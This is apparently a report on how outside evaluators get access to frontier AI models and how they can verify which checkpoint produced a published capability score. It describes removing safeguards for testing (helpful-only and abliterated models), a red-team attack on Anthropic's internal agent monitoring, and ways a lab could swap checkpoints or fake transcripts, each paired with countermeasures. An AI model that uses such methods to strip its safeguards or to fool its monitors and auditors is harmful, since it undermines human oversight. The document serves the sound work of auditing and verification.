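*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts access to a model by depth. With black-box access, a tester sends inputs and reads outputs, sometimes including the chain of thought. This category includes helpful-only models and the option to switch off classifiers, so a tester can measure hacking skill fairly well without looking inside the model. Grey-box access adds fine-tuning on the tester's own data and a partial view of the model's internals, such as the probability of each possible next token. White-box access adds all the activations, the gradients (how a small change to each weight would affect the output), and training towards any goal the tester chooses.

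Token probabilities can save a lot of testing. If a model gives a certain dangerous answer once in 1,000 tries, a tester who can only read outputs needs about 3,000 tries for a 95% chance of seeing it. If the answer is short and known in advance, a tester with the probabilities can calculate the rate from a single query. The probabilities help much less with a long hacking task, where the tester still has to run the attack.

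Charnock and colleagues define three Access Levels that combine depth of access, information about the model, and time with it, which they treat as separate dimensions. AL1 is black-box access with minimal information, AL2 is grey-box access with substantial information, and AL3 is white-box access with comprehensive information. AL1 and AL2 allow at least 20 business days, and AL3 allows more.

An exact re-run depends more on information about the original test than on deep access to the model. Someone who wants to repeat a helpful-only model's score on a hacking benchmark needs the developer's exact test and settings, but not the model's gradients. At AL1, the tester gets the helpful-only model but only brief assertions about the developer's own tests. AL2 adds detailed descriptions of the methods, and AL3 adds full internal reports and transcripts. A developer could support a good replication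 by combining AL1's access to the model with AL3's records of one test, and Charnock and colleagues allow for such mixtures.

### How much a reader must still trust the developer

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose a scale for the confidence that an outside check can justify. They define frontier AI auditing as rigorous work by third parties who verify a developer's safety and security claims and evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards, using deep and secure access to non-public information. Their scale has four AI Assurance Levels:

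- AAL-1 is the best of current practice. Auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can mainly speak about one particular system.
- AAL-2 requires more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements, and a look at risks across the whole company. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.
- AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company.

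An audit at AAL-1 could therefore fail to detect that a developer had handed over a weaker checkpoint than the one it described. Most outside assessments do not reach that level, since they use only public information and products. Brundage and colleagues report that developers who grant deeper access usually do so through individually negotiated contracts, whose terms outsiders rarely see. The developer can then strongly influence when the assessment happens, what it covers and what becomes public.

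### What AISI, CAISI and METR receive

AISI and CAISI test closed models under voluntary agreements with the developers. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* says the company was among the first to sign one. The institutes have had some of the best access of any outside testers, including to unreleased checkpoints and models with their cyber classifiers turned off. Charnock and colleagues add that OpenAI and Anthropic have given the institutes several versions of their classifiers, the classifiers' scores, and details of known weaknesses for testing safeguards. BrainAI Pro's *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI safety* (2025) describes AISI testing OpenAI's protections against biological misuse weekly from May 2025, using non-public tools.

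Time is often the tighter limit. According to Charnock and colleagues, AISI and Apollo Research had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Under the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations.

A few extra days of access can let a tester catch a mistake that would otherwise go unnoticed. The corrected ExploitBench run by Japan's AI Safety Institute took about 74 hours. Apollo had three days with GPT-6 Astra, which would not have been enough to finish that run at the same pace, let alone to learn from an earlier run that the settings were wrong. But during a longer testing window, the developer may keep changing the model while the testers work on an old version.

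AISI and CAISI publish their own reports, and developers also describe outside findings in system cards. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI named the US and UK institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs as its outside testers for o3. It said it reports their findings "where possible and relevant", which leaves OpenAI to decide what to include. Contracts are rarely public, so readers usually cannot tell whether a developer could have asked for changes to an institute's own report.

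METR's access to models has grown unevenly. Under its earlier name, ARC Evals, it tested GPT-4 before release in 2023. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes its view at the time that a reliable judgement would require the final version of the model and fine-tuning by the testers. METR had no formal access arrangements then. AI Lab Watch, a blog about AI companies' safety practices, later wrote that METR seemed to have had no special access to any model since the first half of 2023.

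More recently, METR has reviewed the evidence behind developers' claims in addition to testing models. METR (2025) examined a pilot risk report from Anthropic, and the report's public version already contained much of the evidence. For METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), Anthropic supplied a draft of an internal review and answered more than two dozen questions. That section relied substantially on Anthropic's internal evaluation suites and monitoring. METR could judge whether the argument made sense, and it marked where its own conclusions depended on non-public evidence, but this did not amount to re-running the evaluations. In another project, listed on METR's website, one staff member spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities.

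In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR researchers nearly the same access as its own risk-assessment staff. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* reports that the researchers received company laptops, office space and internal tools, and that Anthropic encouraged its employees to share information with them. METR may publish its findings without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can ask it to remove only narrow categories of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

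So far, METR is the only evaluator in the top tier of Anthropic's three-tier system. Evaluators in the middle tier get less information but, like those in the top tier, can publish freely. Those in the lowest tier, including SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Two outside reports on the same model can therefore deserve different amounts of trust, and each should state its evaluator's tier.

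### Repeating a test and running a different one

An outsider with access can repeat the developer's test or run one of their own. Brundage and colleagues similarly distinguish verification, which confirms a specific claim, from evaluation, which measures something about a system. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) uses "third party assessments" for both, so a reader who learns that outsiders assessed a model can't tell from that whether anyone reran the test behind a published score.

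In nearly all the known work on closed models, outside testers run their own tests rather than repeat the developer's. AISI runs its own attack simulations. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of tests they had run on each other's public models, but each company used its own safety tests, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models*. Both relaxed some of the models' safeguards for the tests. The exercise found problems that the models' developers might have missed, such as worrying behaviour around misuse in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, but it could not have shown that OpenAI had miscounted successes on one of its own benchmarks.

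A developer can also compare results without letting anyone repeat them. Charnock and colleagues mention that OpenAI once attested to METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. This is useful context, but a reader has to trust OpenAI's statement.

Developers promise little on replication in their safety frameworks, the policies in which they explain how they will manage severe risks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve of them for the non-profit SaferAI on 65 criteria, one of which is whether third parties replicate the developer's capability evaluations. The best results were:

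| Framework | Score for third-party replication |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, version 2.2 | 50% |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | 25% |
| Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework | 25% |

No other framework scored above 10%, and five scored zero. On the scoring scale, 50% means the company has a structured approach with important gaps, and 25% means it gives only limited information. Even at Anthropic and OpenAI, third-party involvement was discretionary. All twelve scored zero on promising not to interfere with outsiders' findings.

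The scores measure written commitments, so they may not reflect what companies do in practice. For example, Anthropic's arrangement with METR leaves METR free to publish, which no framework promised. Anthropic also replaced version 2.2 of its policy in February 2026, and the 50% score does not apply to the newer version.

### Laws and pledges as of December 2026

No law yet gives outside testers a clear right to run a developer's helpful-only model before release. The rules and promises that come closest vary widely in strength.

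| Duty or pledge | Status | Does it reach unreleased checkpoints? | Does it reach helpful-only models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 92 | Binding | Unclear if the model is not on the EU market | Not by name, though the wording seems broad enough |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary to sign | Yes, as Charnock and colleagues read it | Yes after release, and probably before |
| Illinois SB 315 | Law, with audits from 2028 | Not necessarily | Not necessarily |
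| Anthropic's embedded evaluators | Voluntary | Probably, for METR | Probably, for METR |
| OpenAI's embedded evaluators | Voluntary | Yes, selected ones | Not mentioned in the announced terms |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Sets no level of access | Sets no level of access |

Article 92 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose model to investigate compliance or serious risks. The Commission can use independent experts and request access to the model through an interface or other technical means. The article doesn't give outside laboratories a right to check scores they doubt.

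The Code of Practice is more specific. Charnock and colleagues read it as requiring signatories to give external evaluators the model versions with the fewest safety mitigations, along with the models' chains of thought, for monitoring after release. They infer that evaluators should get the same versions for the full risk assessment, since the security risks and costs are similar. The inference is reasonable, but the Code requires only "appropriate" access, and they acknowledge that people may disagree about what that means.

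Illinois passed SB 315 in July 2026. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to commission independent compliance audits from 1 January 2028 and publish summaries. A compliance audit checks whether a company met its obligations, which an auditor could probably determine from documents and interviews without running any checkpoint. The law may therefore improve internal records more than access to models.

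In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to place independent evaluators inside the company with access like an employee's, and Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. METR's access at Anthropic is broad enough that it probably includes unreleased and helpful-only models, although the reported terms do not list them.

OpenAI signed its first agreements on 16 November, with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The blogger Zvi quotes the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months, with access to selected unreleased models and training checkpoints, and will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from an employee only if OpenAI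 formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently.

METR will be able to sample checkpoints from OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run. Transluce has six weeks to examine OpenAI's alignment tests and may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Goodfire will analyse models' internals, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. In January, Charnock and colleagues found no case of outsiders piloting white-box access on a closed model, so Goodfire's work may be one of the first such cases.

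Zvi argues that these pilots fall well short of Altman's promise because they are brief, exclude the company's internal chat and limit which employees the evaluators can talk to. He still welcomes them as a first step. The pilots are also of limited use for replication, because they concentrate on whether models misbehave and whether safeguards would catch it, and none of the four is due to try to reproduce a published hacking score.

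Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House accord on 29 September. The accord encourages companies to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), but does not specify how much access the evaluator gets, who pays or who the evaluator reports to. OpenAI says its November agreements fulfil the accord, though under such loose terms a much weaker arrangement might have done so too.

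### Stolen weights and leaked tasks

Developers worry that access could help someone steal a model. The risk depends heavily on the kind of access. If testers use an interface, the weights stay on the developer's servers. Grey-box access can still leak some secrets, since researchers have worked out details of a model's architecture from its token probabilities. White-box access could expose more, including parts of the weights in some cases. Charnock and colleagues reply that developers can provide even white-box access through an interface or on their own premises, with temporary accounts and logs of everything a tester does.

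Outside testers can re-run a hacking evaluation with only black-box access, so the risk of weight theft is a weak objection to letting them do it. Misuse is a more serious concern, because a dishonest tester, or someone who stole a tester's login, could use a helpful-only model to attack real systems. The developer can end that access at any time, which it could not do with stolen weights, but the attacker might already have done damage.

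When testers run private tasks through a developer's interface, the prompts pass through the developer's servers, and testers worry that the developer could train later models on them. AVERI, an auditing institute led by Brundage, has run a pilot with Google to prevent this. MINT Research quotes three Google DeepMind employees, who wrote that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". The employees expect the guarantee to matter most for cybersecurity and government tests.

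A developer that cannot see the prompts cannot easily spot misuse, and it cannot point out that a tester has set the model up badly. Testers who hide their prompts should therefore check their own logs carefully, as the Japanese institute did when GLM-5.3 scored far below expectations.

Hiding prompts from the developer also protects only the tester's tasks. If the tester is repeating the developer's test, the developer already has the tasks and must trust the tester not to leak them. Developers usually guard against leaks with confidentiality agreements and by having the tester work on the developer's premises.

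### Dependence and cost

An evaluator that depends on a developer for access, money or future contracts has a reason to be lenient. Stan Ventures, a marketing company that summarised OpenAI's policy, reports that OpenAI pays assessors or subsidises their computing, and never ties payment to favourable results. OpenAI also reviews drafts, and says it does so only to keep confidential or risky information out of them. These rules prevent direct rewards for favourable reviews, but an evaluator may still fear losing the next contract.

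The first embedded evaluator Anthropic named was Accenture, a large consultancy that already runs a joint business group with Anthropic. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for the work directly. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. By that standard, Accenture is a poor choice however good its staff are. Anthropic has also discussed pilots with non-profits that would fund their own work. This would remove the payment problem, but the evaluators would still depend on Anthropic for access.

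Dependence can also affect a developer's employees. In October, OpenAI dismissed three people for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive company information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to Formosa Deportiva, and OpenAI disputes this. Whoever is right, employees who fear for their jobs will probably tell evaluators less, and an evaluator who relies on interviews may not notice what is missing.

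Brundage and colleagues propose remedies including public disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors, standard contract terms, and ways to pay auditors that don't leave them dependent on the companies they audit. Standard terms seem the easiest to introduce soon, and they would also stop a developer from choosing the evaluator who asks for the least.

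Providing access takes up developers' staff time, and a long evaluation can delay a release. Charnock and colleagues answer that common standards would shorten negotiations and that a single contact person could coordinate the work, as in other industries. Critics of the current arrangements complain instead that developers spend too little. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people cannot audit a frontier laboratory and will struggle just to read all the documents.

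Krell is probably right about a full audit, but six people could easily re-run the tests behind a few important scores, and the computing would be cheap even for a simulation like AISI's Zero Energy. A developer could keep the cost down further by having outsiders repeat only two or three published results of their choice. If the outsiders chose after publication, the developer would have a reason to run every test carefully.

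### Open-weight developers and academics

Once an open-weight model is public, anyone with enough hardware has white-box access to it without needing permission. Outsiders still lack the training data and the developer's internal results. They may also lack access before release, when it matters most, because a developer can't recall weights that people have downloaded. The developer of a closed model can still add filters to the public version after a bad test result.

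Most of the proposals above do little for open-weight models. Brundage and colleagues focus on closed models and say that only part of their framework applies to open-weight ones. Some large open-weight developers have not made even basic written commitments. Stelling and colleagues note that Zhipu AI, now Z.ai, committed at an international summit in 2024 to publish a safety framework but had not done so by the time of their assessment, and that DeepSeek had neither signed that commitment nor published a framework.

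When an open-weight model is altered, the company that holds the modified checkpoint may not have developed the original model. Anthropic, not the developer Z.ai, decides who may test Anthropic's abliterated copy of GLM-5.3. The duties and pledges in the table mainly concern developers' own models, so they probably do not oblige Anthropic to share the copy. METR's researchers at Anthropic may be able to examine it under their employee-level access, and they would be well placed to repeat the measurements of its refusal rates.

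Academics can usually use a closed model only through its public interface, with its safeguards in place. Charnock and colleagues also point to limits on the number of requests, which may leave too few results for a reliable estimate. A researcher who sends hundreds of hacking tasks also risks having their account suspended. Brundage and colleagues recommend legal protection, or safe harbours, for good-faith safety research that follows established practices. This would make testing the product less risky for academics but would not give them a version without safeguards.

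Academics can do much more with open weights. They can remove refusals themselves, compare several copies and publish every setting. Much of the evidence for white-box testing comes from open models. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors who lack some of the necessary expertise use subcontractors. Academics could get non-public access by joining an auditing team this way, but probably under the same limits on publication as the rest of the team.

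## Proving which checkpoint was tested without publishing it

An evaluator with access to a developer's checkpoint still needs to know whether it is the one that produced the published score, since the developer could provide the wrong checkpoint by mistake or on purpose. Cryptography, special hardware and statistical methods can each help link a score to a specific checkpoint without revealing its weights.

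### A fingerprint of the weights

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string. SHA-256, a common one, produces 64 hexadecimal digits. Changing a single weight gives a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files that produce the same string. Nobody can recover the weights from the string either.

The tester hashes the checkpoint before the test and publishes the hash with the score. An auditor later hashes the file that the tester hands over. If the two hashes match, the file is the one the tester committed to. A machine that reads one gigabyte per second can hash a one-terabyte checkpoint in about 17 minutes.

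Two hashes match only if the files are identical. Storing the weights at lower precision, or just in another file format, changes the hash, so the tester should hash the file used in the evaluation. Someone who rebuilds an abliterated checkpoint also can't use the hash to measure how close the copy is, because a near-copy and an unrelated model both fail to match.

A matching hash does not prove that the hashed checkpoint produced the reported transcripts. A laboratory could publish the hash of checkpoint A, run the test on a stronger checkpoint B and report B's score. The auditor would receive A and confirm that its hash matches, but this would not reveal the switch.

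The tester can also commit to the transcripts. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes a commitment as a fingerprint that locks a large piece of data, which its owner can later open at chosen positions. For 410 transcripts, the tester hashes each one, combines the hashes in pairs and hashes again until one string remains, then publishes that string. To open one transcript, the tester gives it to the auditor with about nine of the intermediate hashes, and the auditor can confirm it belongs to the original set without seeing the rest. This prevents the tester from editing a transcript after publishing the string, but not from inventing one beforehand.

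### Hardware that signs what it ran

A trusted execution environment is a shielded part of a computer that the machine's owner cannot inspect or interfere with. The chip holds a secret key that is meant to be impossible to extract, and uses it to sign a statement of what software is running. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) uses this method to tie a model to its benchmark result.

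In their protocol, the environment starts from a public software image, and the developer and auditor check the chip's signature on it. The developer then uploads the encrypted weights, and the auditor uploads the encrypted test code and questions, so neither sees the other's material. The environment runs the test and releases one overall result and a signed statement containing that result and the hashes of the weights, code and questions. The statement goes into a public log. A laboratory that ran checkpoint B could not get a statement with checkpoint A's hash.

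Readers have to trust the hardware vendor, which was Amazon in this prototype, and researchers have repeatedly found attacks on such hardware. Running the test on several vendors' hardware makes a forged result less likely, but also gives an attacker more places to steal the weights from.

Schnabl and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B, compressed to 4 bits per weight, on three benchmarks with 500 prompts each. The shielded version ran on ordinary processors and produced 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 for the uncompressed model on a GPU. With shielding, 100,000 tokens cost $5.80, about 48 times the GPU cost of $0.12. At that speed and price, one attempt with AISI's usual 2.5 million tokens would take about 16 days and cost $145. The paper's summary gives a cost ratio of 21.7, but its detailed figures show that this is for ordinary processors without shielding.

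The researchers expect an overhead as low as five times on GPUs that support shielding, but at the time several of these GPUs could not be combined to run one model, as the largest models require. Hacking tests add another difficulty because the model attacks other computers. If those computers run outside the shielded environment, the signed statement does not cover them, and a tester could make them easier to attack without changing any of the hashes.

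### Proofs that keep the weights secret

A zero-knowledge proof can show that a secret model gave a stated answer without relying on a hardware vendor. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to benchmark scores in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*. The weights stay secret, while the question, the answer and the hash of the weights are public. Software rewrites the model as a long list of arithmetic conditions, and the developer produces a short proof that the secret weights satisfy all of them. Anyone can check the proof in seconds.

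The developer can bundle the proofs for a whole benchmark, or add another proof that reveals only the final score. A reader then has to trust the cryptographic assumptions and the software, but not the developer. The developer can also run the test at normal speed and generate the proofs later, either for every answer or only for those that an auditor challenges.

Producing the proofs is the expensive part. South and colleagues needed 2,781 seconds to prove one inference of a tiny language model with 250,000 parameters, and a language model needs an inference for every token it generates. Later systems are much faster:

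| System | Largest model in the reported test | Tokens processed per second of proving | Hides the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| South and colleagues (2024) | nanoGPT, 250,000 parameters | Less than 0.001 | Yes |
| zkLLM (2024) | 13 billion parameters | 2.6 | Yes |
| Sable (2026) | Qwen2.5-32B | 44 | No |
| FlashProve (2026) | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters | About 110 | Yes |

The zkLLM rate comes from *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*. The rates are only roughly comparable, because the hardware differs and Llama 4 Maverick uses only about 17 billion of its parameters for each token.

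Anthropic and its collaborators released FlashProve in November 2026. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), the developer spends about 39 minutes committing to the weights, and one commitment covers roughly 16 million requests. A proof for a 1,024-token request is 18.78 MB and takes about 17 seconds to check on 24 processor threads. Proving took about 72 times as much GPU time as ordinary serving, and 94 times as much at the heaviest load.

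Anthropic's system for checking which AI model wrote a text has a 1,024-token limit, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026), which is too short for a hacking attempt that runs to millions of tokens. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proves sequences of up to 16,384 tokens and covers every generated token, but its proofs leak some information. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would reveal a closed model's weights. A test with 410 attempts would reach that number at 49 proofs per attempt.

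The proofs from FlashProve and Sable also cover only a version of the model that uses integers, whereas models normally compute with rounded decimal numbers. Ticong, in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, reports that none of 192 ordinary replies matched the integer model's preferred token at every position. Solberg's integer version of Qwen2.5-32B agreed with the original's preferred token at 86.3% of positions. A tester who wants a provable score therefore has to run the whole evaluation on the integer version, which is in effect another checkpoint. On two Qwen3 models, Solberg found that the integer version scored within 1.7 points of the original on tests of knowledge and school mathematics, but small losses could matter more in a long attack.

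*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) proposes leaving the model unchanged, recording its ordinary computation and proving randomly chosen pieces of it, with an allowance for rounding. At the default settings, a developer could skip just under half the computation and still pass. That may be enough to catch a company that secretly serves a cheaper model, but it seems too weak to settle a dispute over a hacking score.

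*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) also checks only parts of a run. Committing to a run of Llama-2-7B took 5.8 milliseconds, while zkLLM needed 388 seconds to prove one. The faster method gives less certainty, since a small falsification can fall outside the parts that the checker opens.

### Comparing two interfaces from outside

An outsider who can only send prompts can still test whether two interfaces serve the same model. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, send the same prompts to both many times and compare the answers. If the models differ, two answers from the same interface should resemble each other more than answers from different interfaces do. For each prompt, the test statistic is

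D = S(A, A) + S(B, B) − 2 S(A, B)

where S is the average number of positions at which two answers have the same token. Suppose two answers from A agree at 12 positions on average, two from B also agree at 12, and one from each agree at 9. Then D = 12 + 12 − 18 = 6. For identical models, D would be zero apart from chance. To see whether chance could produce a 6, the tester shuffles the answers between A and B many times and recalculates D.

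With 25 prompts and about ten answers to each, the test detected changes such as compression or hidden watermarks with a median probability of 77.4%. It also detected light fine-tuning more than half the time, even when the training data were computer code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia. Gao and colleagues checked 31 commercial interfaces to Llama models, for less than $1 each, and found that 11 differed from Meta's published weights. At their 5% false-alarm rate, one or two would be expected to fail by chance if all 31 used the published weights.

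An evaluator with early access could save answers from the tested checkpoint and compare them with the released product's answers, without needing the weights. However, a new filter or system prompt could also change the answers, so a difference would not prove that the weights had changed. Matching answers are also weak evidence that the model is the same. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which used this test on unofficial services selling access to GPT-5 and other models, warns that it covers only the sampled prompts. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that the test is greatly weakened when a provider swaps models for only some requests.

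*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) presents a newer method that handles partial swaps better. It checks where the interface's answers rank among answers from a trusted local copy, so it suits open-weight models but not models whose weights are secret.

### Why the same prompt can give different answers

All these comparisons are harder because a model often gives different answers to the same prompt, even at temperature zero, where tokens are not chosen at random and the answers should be identical. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which 1,000 identical temperature-zero requests to a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters produced 80 different outputs.

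The cause is rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. With three significant digits, 1000 + 4 rounds back to 1000, and adding another 4 changes nothing. Adding 4 + 4 first gives 8, and 1000 + 8 rounds to 1010. A server processes several users' requests together, and the size of the group affects the order in which the server adds numbers. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a small rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and every later token may then differ.

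*MarginGate* (2026) found that changing group size alone changed the next token between 0.32% and 0.59% of the time in two small Llama models, depending on the model and task. If each token has an independent 0.4% chance of changing, a 1,000-token answer will be identical about 2% of the time.

Testers can prevent this. Karvonen and colleagues describe software that keeps the order of additions fixed regardless of group size, which gives identical results on the same hardware. *LLM-42* (2026) instead generates text in the usual way, recomputes it in a fixed order and corrects any mismatch before releasing it. An auditor with the same setup could then compare model outputs exactly.

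### Re-running 20 of 410 attempts

Suppose an auditor inside a laboratory has the committed weights and wants to check 410 recorded hacking attempts, the number Anthropic made with GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench. Repeating them all would take too long, so the auditor picks 20 at random after the laboratory has committed to every transcript. If the laboratory knew the choice earlier, it could make those 20 genuine and fake the rest.

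If 10% of the records (41) are false, the chance that the sample contains at least one is

1 − (369/410 × 368/409 × … × 350/391) ≈ 0.88

With only four false records, the chance falls to 18%. The auditor can do better by considering what the laboratory would gain from cheating. A laboratory that wants to exaggerate a danger would invent successes. If 5 of 50 recorded successes are false, a sample of 20 from all 410 attempts has a 22% chance of including at least one of them, while a sample of 20 from the successes has a 93% chance. A laboratory that wants its model to look safe would hide successes among the failures, so the auditor should sample the failures.

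But the auditor may draw a false record without recognising it. Suppose the model succeeds at a task 30% of the time. A re-run will then fail 70% of the time whether the recorded success was genuine or invented, so one failure is no evidence that the record is false. Comparing the text doesn't help either, because even a re-run of a genuine record soon diverges from the original. If the auditor recognises only three in ten of the false records drawn, the chance of catching at least one falls from 88% to about 46%.

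Repeating the same task many times helps, because it tests the claimed success rate. If the laboratory recorded six successes in ten runs and the auditor gets none in ten, chance alone would produce a difference that large only about 1% of the time. But checking one task this way takes ten runs.

Karvonen and colleagues offer a cheaper way to recognise a false record. When a model samples, many systems add random noise to each token's score and pick the highest total. The noise comes from a seed, a number that the laboratory can save. The auditor feeds the recorded transcript through the committed weights, recreates the noise, and compares the recorded token with the one the weights would have picked:

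gap = total score of the auditor's token − total score of the recorded token

Rounding could easily explain a gap of 0.1 but would hardly explain a gap of 5. The auditor always continues from the recorded text, so an early difference doesn't carry over to later tokens. More than 98% of tokens usually match exactly. The method could distinguish a model from a copy compressed to 4 bits almost perfectly within 300 tokens. Reading a finished transcript is often three to five times faster than generating one.

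The laboratory must not choose the seeds freely, because it could try many and keep only the lucky runs. It could instead derive each seed from the attempt's number and a random value that the auditor supplies before the test. The check covers only what the model wrote. In a hacking test, much of the transcript is output from tools and target systems, so a laboratory could invent the line showing success without changing any of the model's tokens. The auditor should therefore also rerun the saved exploits.

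### What has run at frontier scale

| Method | What a reader must trust | Largest model in the tests above | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash of the weights | That the tester ran the file it hashed | No practical size limit | Ready to use |
| Signed hardware statement | The hardware vendor | Llama 3.1 8B | Prototype for evaluations |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The cryptography and the software | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters | Prototype, for short texts |
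| Model equality test | That the sampled prompts are typical | GPT-5, whose size is not public | Used on commercial services |
| Replay with saved seeds | The auditor, who needs the weights | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Working research software |

Only the equality test has a published use on a closed model that was at the frontier at the time, and the researchers used it to check resellers, not to verify a capability score. FlashProve has been applied to an open-weight model of frontier size, but Ticong notes that Anthropic has not announced any integration into its commercial Claude services. In September 2026, *Beyond Training* found that none of the four vendors it examined had a product offering zero-knowledge proofs.

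Without waiting for any of the prototypes, a laboratory could hash the checkpoint and transcripts, save the seeds, and let an evaluator who already has access to the weights replay a random sample of the transcripts.
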